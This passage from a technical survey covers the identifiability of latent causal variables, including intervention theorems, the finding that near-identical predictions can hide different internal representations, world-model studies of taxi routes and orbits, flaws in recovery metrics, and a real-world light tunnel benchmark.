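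They find the direction of the arrows from third derivatives of the log density. If z₂ = m(z₁) + e₂ and the noise has variance 1, the relevant term of the log density is −(z₂ − m(z₁))²/2. Its second derivative with respect to z₂ is −1 everywhere, while its second derivative with respect to z₁ is −m′(z₁)² + (z₂ − m(z₁))·m″(z₁), which changes with z₂ if m is curved. So a latent with no effects has a constant second derivative, and one with effects generally does not. The algorithm finds a latent with no effects, identifies its causes, sets it aside and repeats. If m is a straight line in every environment, all the third derivatives are zero and the theorem's conditions fail. The theorem therefore covers a spring that stiffens as it stretches but not an ideal linear one.

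The environments must also differ in enough independent ways. Under Ng and colleagues' formula, the two-joint arm needs at least eight environments and the chain with a wrist needs at least 14. Ng and colleagues tested the method only on simulations with three latents. The plots show a clear one-to-one match for two of the latents and a looser match for the third, as the theorem allows.

| Work | Observation map | Latents | Data | Recovery |
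|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Normal running and one perfect intervention per latent | Graph, and latents up to order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth invertible map | Linear, Gaussian | Same | Same |
| Both of these works | As above | As above | Soft interventions that change more than noise | Ancestor relations only |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth invertible map | Any smooth mechanisms | Two perfect interventions per latent, in known pairs | Graph, and latents componentwise |
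| Varıcı and colleagues | Any smooth invertible map | Any smooth mechanisms | Normal running and two perfect interventions per latent, pairs unknown | Same |
| Ng and colleagues | Any smooth invertible map | Nonlinear with Gaussian noise | Many environments, soft changes, unknown targets | Graph, and latents mixed with surrounding parents |

Limits on the joint angles can resolve the ambiguity. Varıcı and colleagues list a result by Ahuja and others in which soft interventions are enough for full recovery if the latents are bounded and the observation map is polynomial. If the arm can reach every combination of shoulder and elbow angles, the set of possible angle pairs is a rectangle. Replacing z₂ with z₂ + c·z₁ slants the rectangle, so a model family that requires a rectangle excludes this alternative. The argument fails if a spring is stiff enough to make some combinations impossible.

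### Matching views

Multi-view methods compare individual pictures instead of the whole datasets we have compared so far. Suppose that for each picture of the arm and a target on the table, we have a second with the arm in the same pose but the target somewhere else. We can train an encoder to give both pictures the same output while preserving as much information as possible. If the output depended on the target, it would differ within some pairs, so it can depend only on the arm. Because the encoder preserves as much information as possible, the output also determines the arm's pose. This gives blockwise recovery of the latents the two views share, even if those latents cause one another.

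Two cameras running at the same time can also provide such pairs, if one sees the arm and the target while the other sees the arm and a lamp. With more views, the overlap of two shared blocks can isolate a smaller block, in the best case a single latent. Latents that differ between views generally remain unidentified, but Yao and colleagues show that we can recover them if they are independent of the shared ones and the encoder keeps all the information in the picture.

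These pairs are much more informative than the paired datasets of von Kügelgen and colleagues, in which no picture in one dataset has a counterpart in the other. They are also harder to get, because a "before and after" pair must show what the same scene would have looked like with only one thing changed, and outside a simulator something else usually changes as well.

### Invariance instead of causality

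Yao and colleagues argue that causality is less central to these theorems than it seems. In their view, each theorem relies on a group of latents having some property that stays the same across parts of the data. In matching views, this property is the latents' exact values. In interventional data, it can be the distribution of every latent that the intervention does not affect. In video, it can be the rule by which some latents change from one frame to the next.

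Yao and colleagues' general theorem mainly requires that the encoder keep all the information about the unchanged latents and that the selected part of its output have the same unchanged property. It also assumes that any function that depends on other latents would break this property. Under these conditions, the encoder recovers the unchanged latents as a block. Yao and colleagues derive 30 published results as special cases, but they exclude one line of work whose proofs come from nonlinear ICA with side information.

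They support the argument with an experiment on a "nintervention", a change that makes no causal sense. In a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, they replaced z₂ with fresh random values but generated z₃ from the old z₂. This left the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged, and a standard method for interventional data still recovered those two variables as a block. The block predicted z₁ and z₃ with an R² of 0.86 and 0.87, but z₂ with only 0.07. The method therefore needed unchanged distributions but not a real intervention.

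Yao and colleagues applied the idea to estimating how exposure to a chemical affected grooming in ants, using a classifier's predictions from videos. They added a penalty that made the classifier's error similar across experiments. In one of their two settings, the bias in the estimated effect fell from about 100% of the true effect to 20%.

Invariance can identify variables, but Yao and colleagues note that finding the graph takes further assumptions, either about interventions or about the form of the causal model. For example, the interventions don't show whether z₂ influences z₃. Without the graph, a model cannot predict the effects of interventions that are absent from the training data, and a safety proof usually needs such predictions.

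The invariance account describes how many of the proofs work, but choosing a valid invariance often still depends on knowing what the experimenter did. Yao and colleagues also derive recovery of each latent from one imperfect intervention per latent, with no restriction on the form of the mechanisms. But in the two-joint example, the elbow angle z₂ and the alternative z₂ + c·z₁ fit every soft intervention equally well. The result can hold only where the assumption about breaking the property already excludes such alternatives, and here it does not. The elbow angle differs from these alternatives in that someone cut its causes and set it directly, which is a causal fact about the experiment.

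### When a robot's actions count as interventions

A robot's motor commands constantly change its surroundings and can serve as interventions, but ordinary commands do not meet the conditions of the strongest theorems. A torque on the elbow changes its next angle, but that angle still depends on the previous one, so the intervention is soft. The torque also pushes back on the upper arm, so the intervention has two targets.

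Yao and colleagues point out that an action in the middle of a video is not an intervention in the traditional sense, because the system does not restart with fresh noise. The action also does not produce a matching view, because everything else keeps moving. Methods for such data can separate the latents that an action affects from the rest, unless something like the spring links the two groups within a time step.

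If an action has several targets and the learner assumes it has one, the learner can find the wrong variables. Suppose the shoulder and elbow angles, z₁ and z₂, are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. One command pushes both joints forward by the same amount, and another pushes the shoulder forward and the elbow back by that amount. In the coordinates z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, which are also independent, each command changes only one variable. A learner that assumes single targets will choose these coordinates over the joint angles, and more data from the same commands will not correct it. Varying the actions enough to learn their effects, as the action-excitation margin requires, does not prevent this error.

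The same thing can happen with a perfect intervention. In some arms both motors sit at the base, and a belt connects one of them to the forearm. That motor sets the forearm's direction relative to the table, z₁ + z₂, and not the elbow angle. If it moves at random, z₁ + z₂ becomes independent of the shoulder, and the theorems identify z₁ + z₂ as the second latent, which is the rival with c = 1. This answer is reasonable, because the motor controls the forearm's direction. But a limit proved for the forearm's direction would not apply to the elbow angle.

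Some theorems cover actions with several targets, but they either need a more restrictive assumption or identify the latents less completely. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) allows perfect interventions on several latents at once, but only with a linear observation map. The proof uses the fact that fixing some latents reduces the number of directions in which the data vary. Camera images mix the latents nonlinearly, so another method would first have to reduce that mixture to a linear one. The theorem of Ng and colleagues allows nonlinear maps and soft actions, but leaves latents mixed with their surrounding parents.

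An intervention with an unknown target is often less of a problem for identification than one with several targets. Squires and colleagues can tell from the data which datasets share a target, and Buchholz and colleagues don't need to know this in advance either. Both proofs assume that each intervention targets one latent variable and that every latent variable is targeted at least once.

The second requirement is hard for a robot to meet because its motors control only some of the latents. They do not move a person standing by the table or change the load that someone else puts in the gripper. Engineers would have to arrange those changes separately, without altering the observation map. If a technician holds the elbow in place by hand and the hand appears in the pictures, the same pose no longer produces the same image, and the comparison between datasets fails.

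## Accurate prediction with the wrong internal state

Most identifiability theorems assume that the learned model matches the data distribution exactly, which no trained network does. Some guarantees still hold when the mismatch is small, such as the error bounds for POMDPs and LeJEPA. But with the kind of network used for language models and image classifiers, two models can make almost identical predictions and have very different representations.

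### Exact agreement gives a linear map

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that choose among a fixed set of labels, such as the classes of a picture or the next token (word or piece of a word) in a text. The network turns an input x into an embedding f(x), a list of M numbers, and each label y has an output vector w(y) of the same length. The probability of a label is

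p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·w(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·w(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. This formula, called a softmax, covers language models such as GPT-3 and many image classifiers.

If two such models give every label the same probability for every input, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. This is because, for any reference label y₀, the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) is f(x)·(w(y) − w(y₀)), which must be the same in both models. M suitable labels give M linear equations, which we can solve for one model's embedding in terms of the other's. The embeddings and the differences between output vectors must each span all M dimensions, which is called the "diversity" condition. GPT-2 should meet it easily, since it has roughly 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

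The theorem relates two models, so it connects an embedding to the true latents only if the process that produced the labels has the same form as those models.

### Nearly equal predictions, different embeddings

The usual measure of the gap between two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p′) over data drawn from the first model. It is zero only if the models agree exactly. Training by maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution, but Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small divergence does not guarantee similar embeddings. For any positive number, however small, some pair of models has a KL divergence below it and embeddings that no linear map can relate.

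Suppose a network looks at a picture of the robot arm and predicts which quarter of the table the fingertip will be in next. The construction then works as follows:

1. Take a model whose output vectors all have length ρ. Each picture's embedding points towards the output vector of the correct quarter.
2. Build a second model by permuting the output vectors, for example by swapping "right" and "back".
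3. Move each cluster of embeddings with its output vector, keeping its length and its angle to that vector.
4. Increase ρ in both models and leave the embeddings where they are.

| Next quarter | Embedding in the first model | Embedding in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Front | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Right | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Back | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Left | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

With ρ = 3, both models give the correct quarter a probability of 0.91. Their predictions differ only for the wrong quarters. A quarter that gets 0.045 in the first model may get 0.002 in the second. As ρ grows, these small probabilities shrink exponentially, while the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities grows only in proportion to ρ. The KL divergence therefore falls from 0.13 at ρ = 3 to 0.015 at ρ = 6 and 0.00007 at ρ = 12.

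The embeddings never get any closer. Front and back are opposite points in the first model but at right angles in the second. A linear map always sends opposite points to opposite points, so none can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's. The difference matters if a person stands near the front right corner and engineers want a warning whenever the fingertip is about to enter the front or right quarter. A straight line can separate those two quarters from the others in the first model but not in the second.

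Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair built this way. When they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured the similarity of the two representations by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if each representation is a linear function of the other. This correlation never rose above 0.001.

### Distances that do control the embedding

The KL divergence misses the disagreement because it weights each label by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance based on log probabilities without that weighting, so a disagreement about a one-in-a-million label can count as much as one about a likely label. The distance rescales the two models' log probabilities and measures how much the difference between them varies across inputs and across labels. For the simulated pair, it stayed at about 1.32 for every value of ρ.

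If the distance is at most ε, then a dissimilarity score between the M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε. The score is 0 for linearly equivalent models. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, so ε must be less than 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

The experiments on real images fall well outside this range. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses, much as in the construction. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. But their KL divergence was 1.13, so their predictions were not close. The experiment shows that models with nearly equal test losses can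 have different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

Larger networks seem to learn more similar representations. On a synthetic task with two-dimensional inputs, the researchers trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. As width increased, the distances between the networks' distributions shrank and their representations became more similar, and both measures varied less from run to run. The theorem does not explain this trend, which presumably comes from how wide networks learn.

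A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the models' raw scores f(x)·w(y), or logits. A small logit distance also guarantees nearly linear equivalence. The KL divergence can then give a guarantee too, but only if no label's probability ever falls below some τ. In that case

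(logit distance)² ≤ 4 (log τ)² / τ × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". On a synthetic task, students trained on the KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but the mean canonical correlation between their internal representations and the teacher's was only 0.58. Students trained on logits had the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.999. On pictures of birds, the teacher's embedding also encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier barely beat chance at predicting these attributes from the KL students' embeddings, even though those students classified the birds more accurately than the logit students did.

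### A street map learned from taxi routes

These constructions show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what trained sequence models learn about a world with a known, finite set of states, the street map of Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a taxi's origin, its destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next direction. They used three sets of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks.

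A model that predicts exactly the valid next moves in every situation has recovered the whole set of valid routes, but one that is nearly right may have recovered nothing. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random, regardless of the game so far, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

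They therefore tested longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. Their distinction test checks whether the model finds the continuations that are valid after only one of two routes that lead to different states. The last two columns below give the share of routes that were valid when each turn the model chose had the stated probability of being replaced by a random valid turn.

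| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but detours at 1% of steps made almost a third of its routes invalid. Its training data contained no examples of recovering from wrong turns, so the failure is partly the familiar problem of a behaviour policy that never takes certain actions.

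Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map.

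That conclusion was too strong for the random-walk model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the model's internal activations and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of the intersections tested, the researchers could read off the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. They could also predict the next intersection for 89% of combinations of a position and a legal move. The model also used this information. When they changed the internal position to a different intersection, the model's next move usually suited the new intersection.

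The model's routes looked incoherent because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of a few hundred dimensions. On long trips that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for another intersection can overwhelm it. The model then makes a move that is legal elsewhere but not at its current position. Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by artificially strengthening the correct signal. The share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These errors depend on the situation, unlike the random ones in the control experiment, which may be why they distorted the reconstructed map so much more.

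The original conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. Earlier, a linear classifier had identified the current intersection in over 90% of examples for both models, but that figure is an average over positions in routes, so it doesn't measure how many intersections can be reliably decoded.

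Neither accurate next-turn predictions nor invalid routes are enough to tell whether a network's internal map is good. To find out what state a network has learned, engineers need to look inside it as well as test its output.

### Orbits without the force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

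They then trained the model further on a small number of true gravitational forces, reasoning that a model with a Newtonian state should easily learn the rest. Its predictions for other points were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for a formula that described the model's predicted forces. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state as input.

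The data may not contain the information needed to pass this test. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow nearly the same path, although the force on the heavy one is greater. No method could reliably recover the planet's mass from positions alone. The missing mass information doesn't explain all of the failure, though, because positions do determine the distance, and three of the five formulas leave it out.

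In a broader test that did not rely on the force, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of the true state. They then compared its extrapolations with those of a model that was given the state. The orbit model often treated similar states differently, and it often failed to distinguish states that were different.

The researchers also applied this approach to the board game Othello. Networks fine-tuned to output the board often predicted a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. In terms of partition refinement, these networks seem to have grouped boards well by their allowed next moves but split those groups badly.

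Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit result is largely due to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

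| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The numbers measure how well a linear function of the network's activations predicts each quantity. The network represents forces, as Newton did, when its memory is short, and fits ellipses, as Kepler did, when its memory is long. The long-memory network also predicts better.

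The ellipse is not a wrong state in the sense of identifiability theory. All the orbits in this simplified data set had the same sun, so the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. An invertible map therefore relates the two descriptions, and undisturbed orbits provide no evidence for one over the other. Their predictions would differ if a passing star pulled on the planet, because the force law extends to that case and a fixed ellipse does not.

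The result for forces is also less impressive than it looks, because a network that predicts the next position from the last two already has nearly everything a linear function needs to compute the force components. Over a short time step, acceleration is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the present one plus the previous one. The reply shows that the choice of inputs and memory strongly affects which variables a network represents, but not that the original model would have recovered the force law with better inputs.

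### Do larger models converge?

Separately trained networks often learn surprisingly similar representations. We would expect the representations to differ if an accurate model could end up with any of many. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same items as similar to each other, and suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

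Part of the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that common similarity scores rise with network size even if the representations are unrelated. Wider representations have more chance correlations in a limited sample. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the best pair. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items in one model and subtracted the similarity score that was left. After this correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for scores that compare whole representations, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained.

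*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes the first half of that finding, arguing that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend, so whether whole representations converge remains open. Shared architecture is another possible cause of agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models had a similarity score of 0.86 with random weights and 0.61 after training.

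*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the models are converging to. What they converge to matters more for a safety proof, because networks can agree with each other without having found the real variables. If two representations agree only on which points are nearest neighbours, one can even be a nonlinearly distorted version of the other.

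### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for a guarantee instead of a trend. Suppose two models give the same joint distribution to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but use different latents. When can the owner of the first model be sure that its latent is a function of the second model's latent, whatever that is? Both latents must satisfy the first of these conditions, and the first model's latent must also satisfy the second:

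- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the second model's latent, so that latent must contain everything they have in common. Redundancy means that the natural latent is part of what they have in common, so the second model's latent determines it. Redundancy is also necessary for this result, because the second model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent and still satisfy mediation.

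Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version. They measure how far the first model's latent is from being redundant by the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about it after seeing one observation. If that uncertainty is at most ε_red, and the second model's latent satisfies mediation to within ε_med bits, then knowing the second model's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the first model's.

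For example, suppose the arm's elbow bends left or right with equal probability, and each of two cameras reports the direction correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. Given the direction, the two reports are independent, so mediation holds exactly. The direction starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and one report reduces this to 0.08 bits. Any other latent that fully explains the link between the cameras therefore leaves at most 0.16 bits. If the second model uses the first camera's report as its latent, 0.08 bits remain. If the cameras are right only 90% of the time, the bound rises to 0.94 bits and guarantees almost nothing.

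The hidden state of the fair coin with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 fails the test because no flip determines it, even though it satisfies mediation. It should fail, because the equivalent one-state coin has no hidden state to translate it into.

The approximate theorem also applies to a network that predicts the second camera's report from the first camera's. If its predictions are within a KL divergence of ε bits of the best possible ones, its representation satisfies mediation to within ε, so it must retain most of the information about any nearly redundant latent. The two models of the fingertip fit this pattern, since both preserve the next quarter and differ only in how they arrange the quarters.

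Natural latents guarantee that a translation exists, but not that it is simple. Any invertible recoding of a natural latent is also a natural latent, so the latent is recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible map. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sides would still have to work out which of their concepts correspond. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree exactly on the observations.

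## How recovery is measured, and a test on a physical system

Researchers usually check what a trained encoder has recovered by running it on data whose true latents they know and comparing the learned variables with those latents. They use several scores, which test for different classes of transformations between the true and learned variables.

### Three common scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) starts from the correlation between every true latent and every learned variable. It ignores the signs, pairs each latent with a different learned variable so that the total is as large as possible, and takes the average:

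MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, y_π(j))|,

where d is the number of latents and y = f(x) the learned variables. The score is 1 if every learned variable is a rescaled copy of one latent, so it tests for recovery up to permutation and scaling. A version with rank correlations also allows warped scales and therefore tests for componentwise recovery.

R² tests for affine recovery. It is the share of the latents' variance explained by a linear probe, a linear regression on all the learned variables together.

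DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and papers mostly report disentanglement. A probe again predicts each latent, and we record how important each learned variable is to each prediction. If p is the list of one learned variable's importances for the d latents, scaled to sum to one, that variable scores 1 − H(p)/log d, where H is the entropy. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by each variable's total importance. It is 1 if each learned variable helps to predict only one latent. This is close to componentwise recovery, except that several learned variables may describe the same latent.

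Suppose the shoulder and elbow angles are independent with variance 1, and a model has learned them rotated by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | All four correlations have size 1/√2, so both pairings give the same average | 0.71 |
| R² | z₁ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2 and z₂ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2, so the regression is exact | 1 |
| DCI | Both learned variables matter equally for both angles, so H(p) = log 2 | 0 |

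The meaning of an MCC score depends on the number of latents. For two independent latents, 0.71 is the lowest score any rotation can give. A rotation that mixes 16 latents in equal proportions would give 0.25.

Zheng and colleagues use R² to check that a representation keeps the whole state, and MCC to check that it separates the individual latents. Their method, DSReg, rotates a trained LeJEPA representation until each learned variable affects as few of the observed quantities as possible. A rotation cannot change R², but in their simulations DSReg's rotation raised the MCC to nearly 1 whenever no two latents affected exactly the same set of quantities. When two latents affected the same set, the method recovered them as a pair but did not separate them.

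### Where the scores go wrong

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, R² in nine and DCI in two. The researchers then tested the scores on variables constructed by formula to stand in for learned ones. They trained no model, so any misleading result came from the score itself.

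The running example is a circuit with a current I flowing through a resistor. The resistance R depends on the temperature T, and the voltage is V = IR, so these four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. An encoder that outputs just T and I loses no information, and one that outputs all four is also right, at a different level of description.

Joshi and colleagues set four requirements for a good score. It should be unaffected by correlations between the latents, be perfect exactly when the encoder has recovered everything that varies independently, stay the same when the encoder has spare outputs, and be near zero for random codes. None of the scores they tested meets all four.

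Correlated latents can inflate the MCC. An encoder that outputs y₁ = z₁ + z₂/2 and y₂ = z₂ + z₁/2 mixes the two joint angles. Its MCC is 0.89 if the angles are uncorrelated, but 0.99 if a spring gives them a correlation of 0.9. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, the MCC of a mixed representation reached 0.97 in this way. Correlation can also lower the score. For the 45-degree rotation, the same spring reduces the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the difference between two similar angles correlates weakly with either of them.

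DCI errs in the other direction, scoring mixed representations so low that they look useless. Correlation does not affect R², but R² cannot detect mixing. So when a spring links the joints, none of the three metrics can reliably show whether the elbow has its own coordinate.

In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a score called T-MEX for this situation. It tests whether a learned variable still depends on a latent once we know all the other latents, and counts the results that differ from what the theorem implies. A good elbow coordinate may correlate with the shoulder, but for a fixed elbow angle it should not change with the shoulder. The result depends on the power of the statistical tests, and a stiff spring leaves little variation to test. Joshi and colleagues find that T-MEX only partly solves the problem of correlation.

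Missing latents cause a different error. If an encoder keeps only one of ten independent latents, the MCC is still 1, because it averages only over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data DCI's disentanglement score is also 1, because latents that no variable predicts have no importance and so get no weight. They describe their experiment inconsistently, though, saying in one place that the score stays perfect and in another that it falls steadily as latents are dropped. R² correctly falls to about 0.1, but it also penalises an encoder for leaving out a quantity like the voltage, which depends on two others and adds no information.

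Having more outputs than latents also distorts the scores. An encoder may store an angle as its sine and cosine, which together determine it. MCC pairs the angle with only one of them and gives about 0.85, and it falls to about 0.65 when ten outputs share each latent. DCI scores this case correctly, but for a linear mixture, the DCI score rises from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of outputs grows from 1.5 to 10 times the number of latents.

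With few samples, even random numbers can get a high MCC, because with enough outputs some will match each latent by chance. Pure noise scored an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many outputs as samples, while R², measured on held-out data, stayed near zero. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable when the number of outputs exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, as it often does in studies of language models. This is only a rule of thumb, because the chance level can vary even at this same ratio. Their formula for it, √(2 log m / n) for m outputs and n samples, gives 0.21 for 10 outputs and 100 samples but 0.04 for 1,000 outputs and 10,000 samples.

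They recommend computing every score for a random encoder with the same numbers of outputs, latents and samples. If the latents are independent and the encoder has one output for each, all three scores are reliable. They prefer R² for correlated latents, and several scores together for encoders with more outputs than latents. R² is safe for testing affine recovery, but it cannot support a claim about the elbow angle alone.

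### The light tunnel

Most published tests use synthetic data that satisfy the assumptions of the method being tested. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical device, a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarizers and a camera. A computer sets five inputs, which serve as the latents: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarizers. Other sensors measure the light at several points, the electric current and, with some noise, the two angles.

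Pixel values are roughly linear in the three brightness settings until the camera overexposes. The polarizers dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, so overall brightness reveals only the difference between the angles. But reflections off the polarizer frames form a halo at the edge of the image that shows each polarizer's position. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted all five inputs with an R² of 0.976, so the images clearly contain the information needed to recover them.

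Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. They also ran each method on simulated data, made by feeding the same inputs to a noise-free simulator. A small network trained on real photographs generated the simulated images, and physical formulas generated the sensor readings.

| Method | Score (ideal value) | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning from interventions | MCC (1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
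| Contrastive learning from interventions | Errors in the graph (0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Matching views | R² for the shared inputs (1) | High for colours, low for angles | Similar |
| CITRIS, for video with interventions | R² for the matching input (1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, for video with interventions | Highest R² for a wrong input (0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method is Buchholz and colleagues' classifier. The computer drew the inputs from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as the theorem requires, and the researchers took 10,000 pictures without intervention and 10,000 under an intervention on each input. They describe the interventions as shifts in the mean. A shift would not satisfy the theorem if the input still depended on its causes, but *CIDER-FM* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that the intervened inputs were randomised. On real images, five training runs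 produced five very different causal graphs.

The matching-views method, by Dingling Yao and others, estimates what two kinds of measurement have in common. Images and light-sensor readings share the three colours, which the method recovered with an R² of roughly 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. It did so even though different colours can produce similar sensor readings, which violates the invertibility assumption.

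Images and an angle sensor share just one polarizer angle, and the sensor's reading is almost a linear function of it. The R² for the angle was mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, even though this should have been the easier case. The sensor's encoder had learned the angle, but the image encoder had not. When the researchers trained the same image encoder on labelled angles, it reached an R² of 0.993, so it was capable of the task. They suggest that the faint traces of the angles in the images are hard to find without labels.

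CITRIS learns from a sequence in which the inputs evolve and an intervention occasionally resets one of them. It receives the target of every intervention, and its theory allows for noise. It failed on both real and simulated data, and Gamella and colleagues could not determine why. They skipped the original procedure's step of using the true latents to select among models, because a real application would not have them.

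### Sensor noise and the limits of the test

Only the contrastive method did much better on simulated data, and Gamella and colleagues conclude that this method is highly sensitive to noise in the observations. The light source flickers at 2,000 cycles per second, which interacts with the camera's sensor, and the camera also adds noise. The positions of the polarizers change the relative strength of these effects, so they can't be treated as independent noise added to a clean image. The theorem assumes a noise-free observation map, and its extension to added noise would not cover this case. Detecting an intervention from noisy images is also statistically hard.

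Poor training settings are a less likely explanation, because the average R² on this task never exceeded 0.36 in a search over 54 combinations of settings. But the simulator also smooths away fine reflections, so the real and simulated images differ in more than noise. A cleaner test would add realistic noise to the simulated images and leave everything else unchanged.

The other two methods gave similar results on both kinds of data, so real-world noise is not the main problem. The researchers reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and tried many settings, but they cannot rule out that a different architecture or more data would help.

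The benchmark's design also limits what its results can show. A computer generates the five inputs, so their causal relationships are artificial and the benchmark tests only the observation map. Failure on such a simple system is a reason to doubt that a method will work on harder ones, but success would not guarantee that it will. The benchmark also covers only three methods, chosen partly because their code was available, so the results cannot establish whether the field's methods work in general.

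As of December 2026, no later paper seems to have reported recovering all five inputs from the tunnel's images without labels. Later studies have used the tunnel for easier problems. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) recovered all 23 true causal links from 40,000 measurements, along with four false ones, but its algorithm received the brightness settings directly. For its image experiment, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) used labels to train linear probes on a pretrained network's features.

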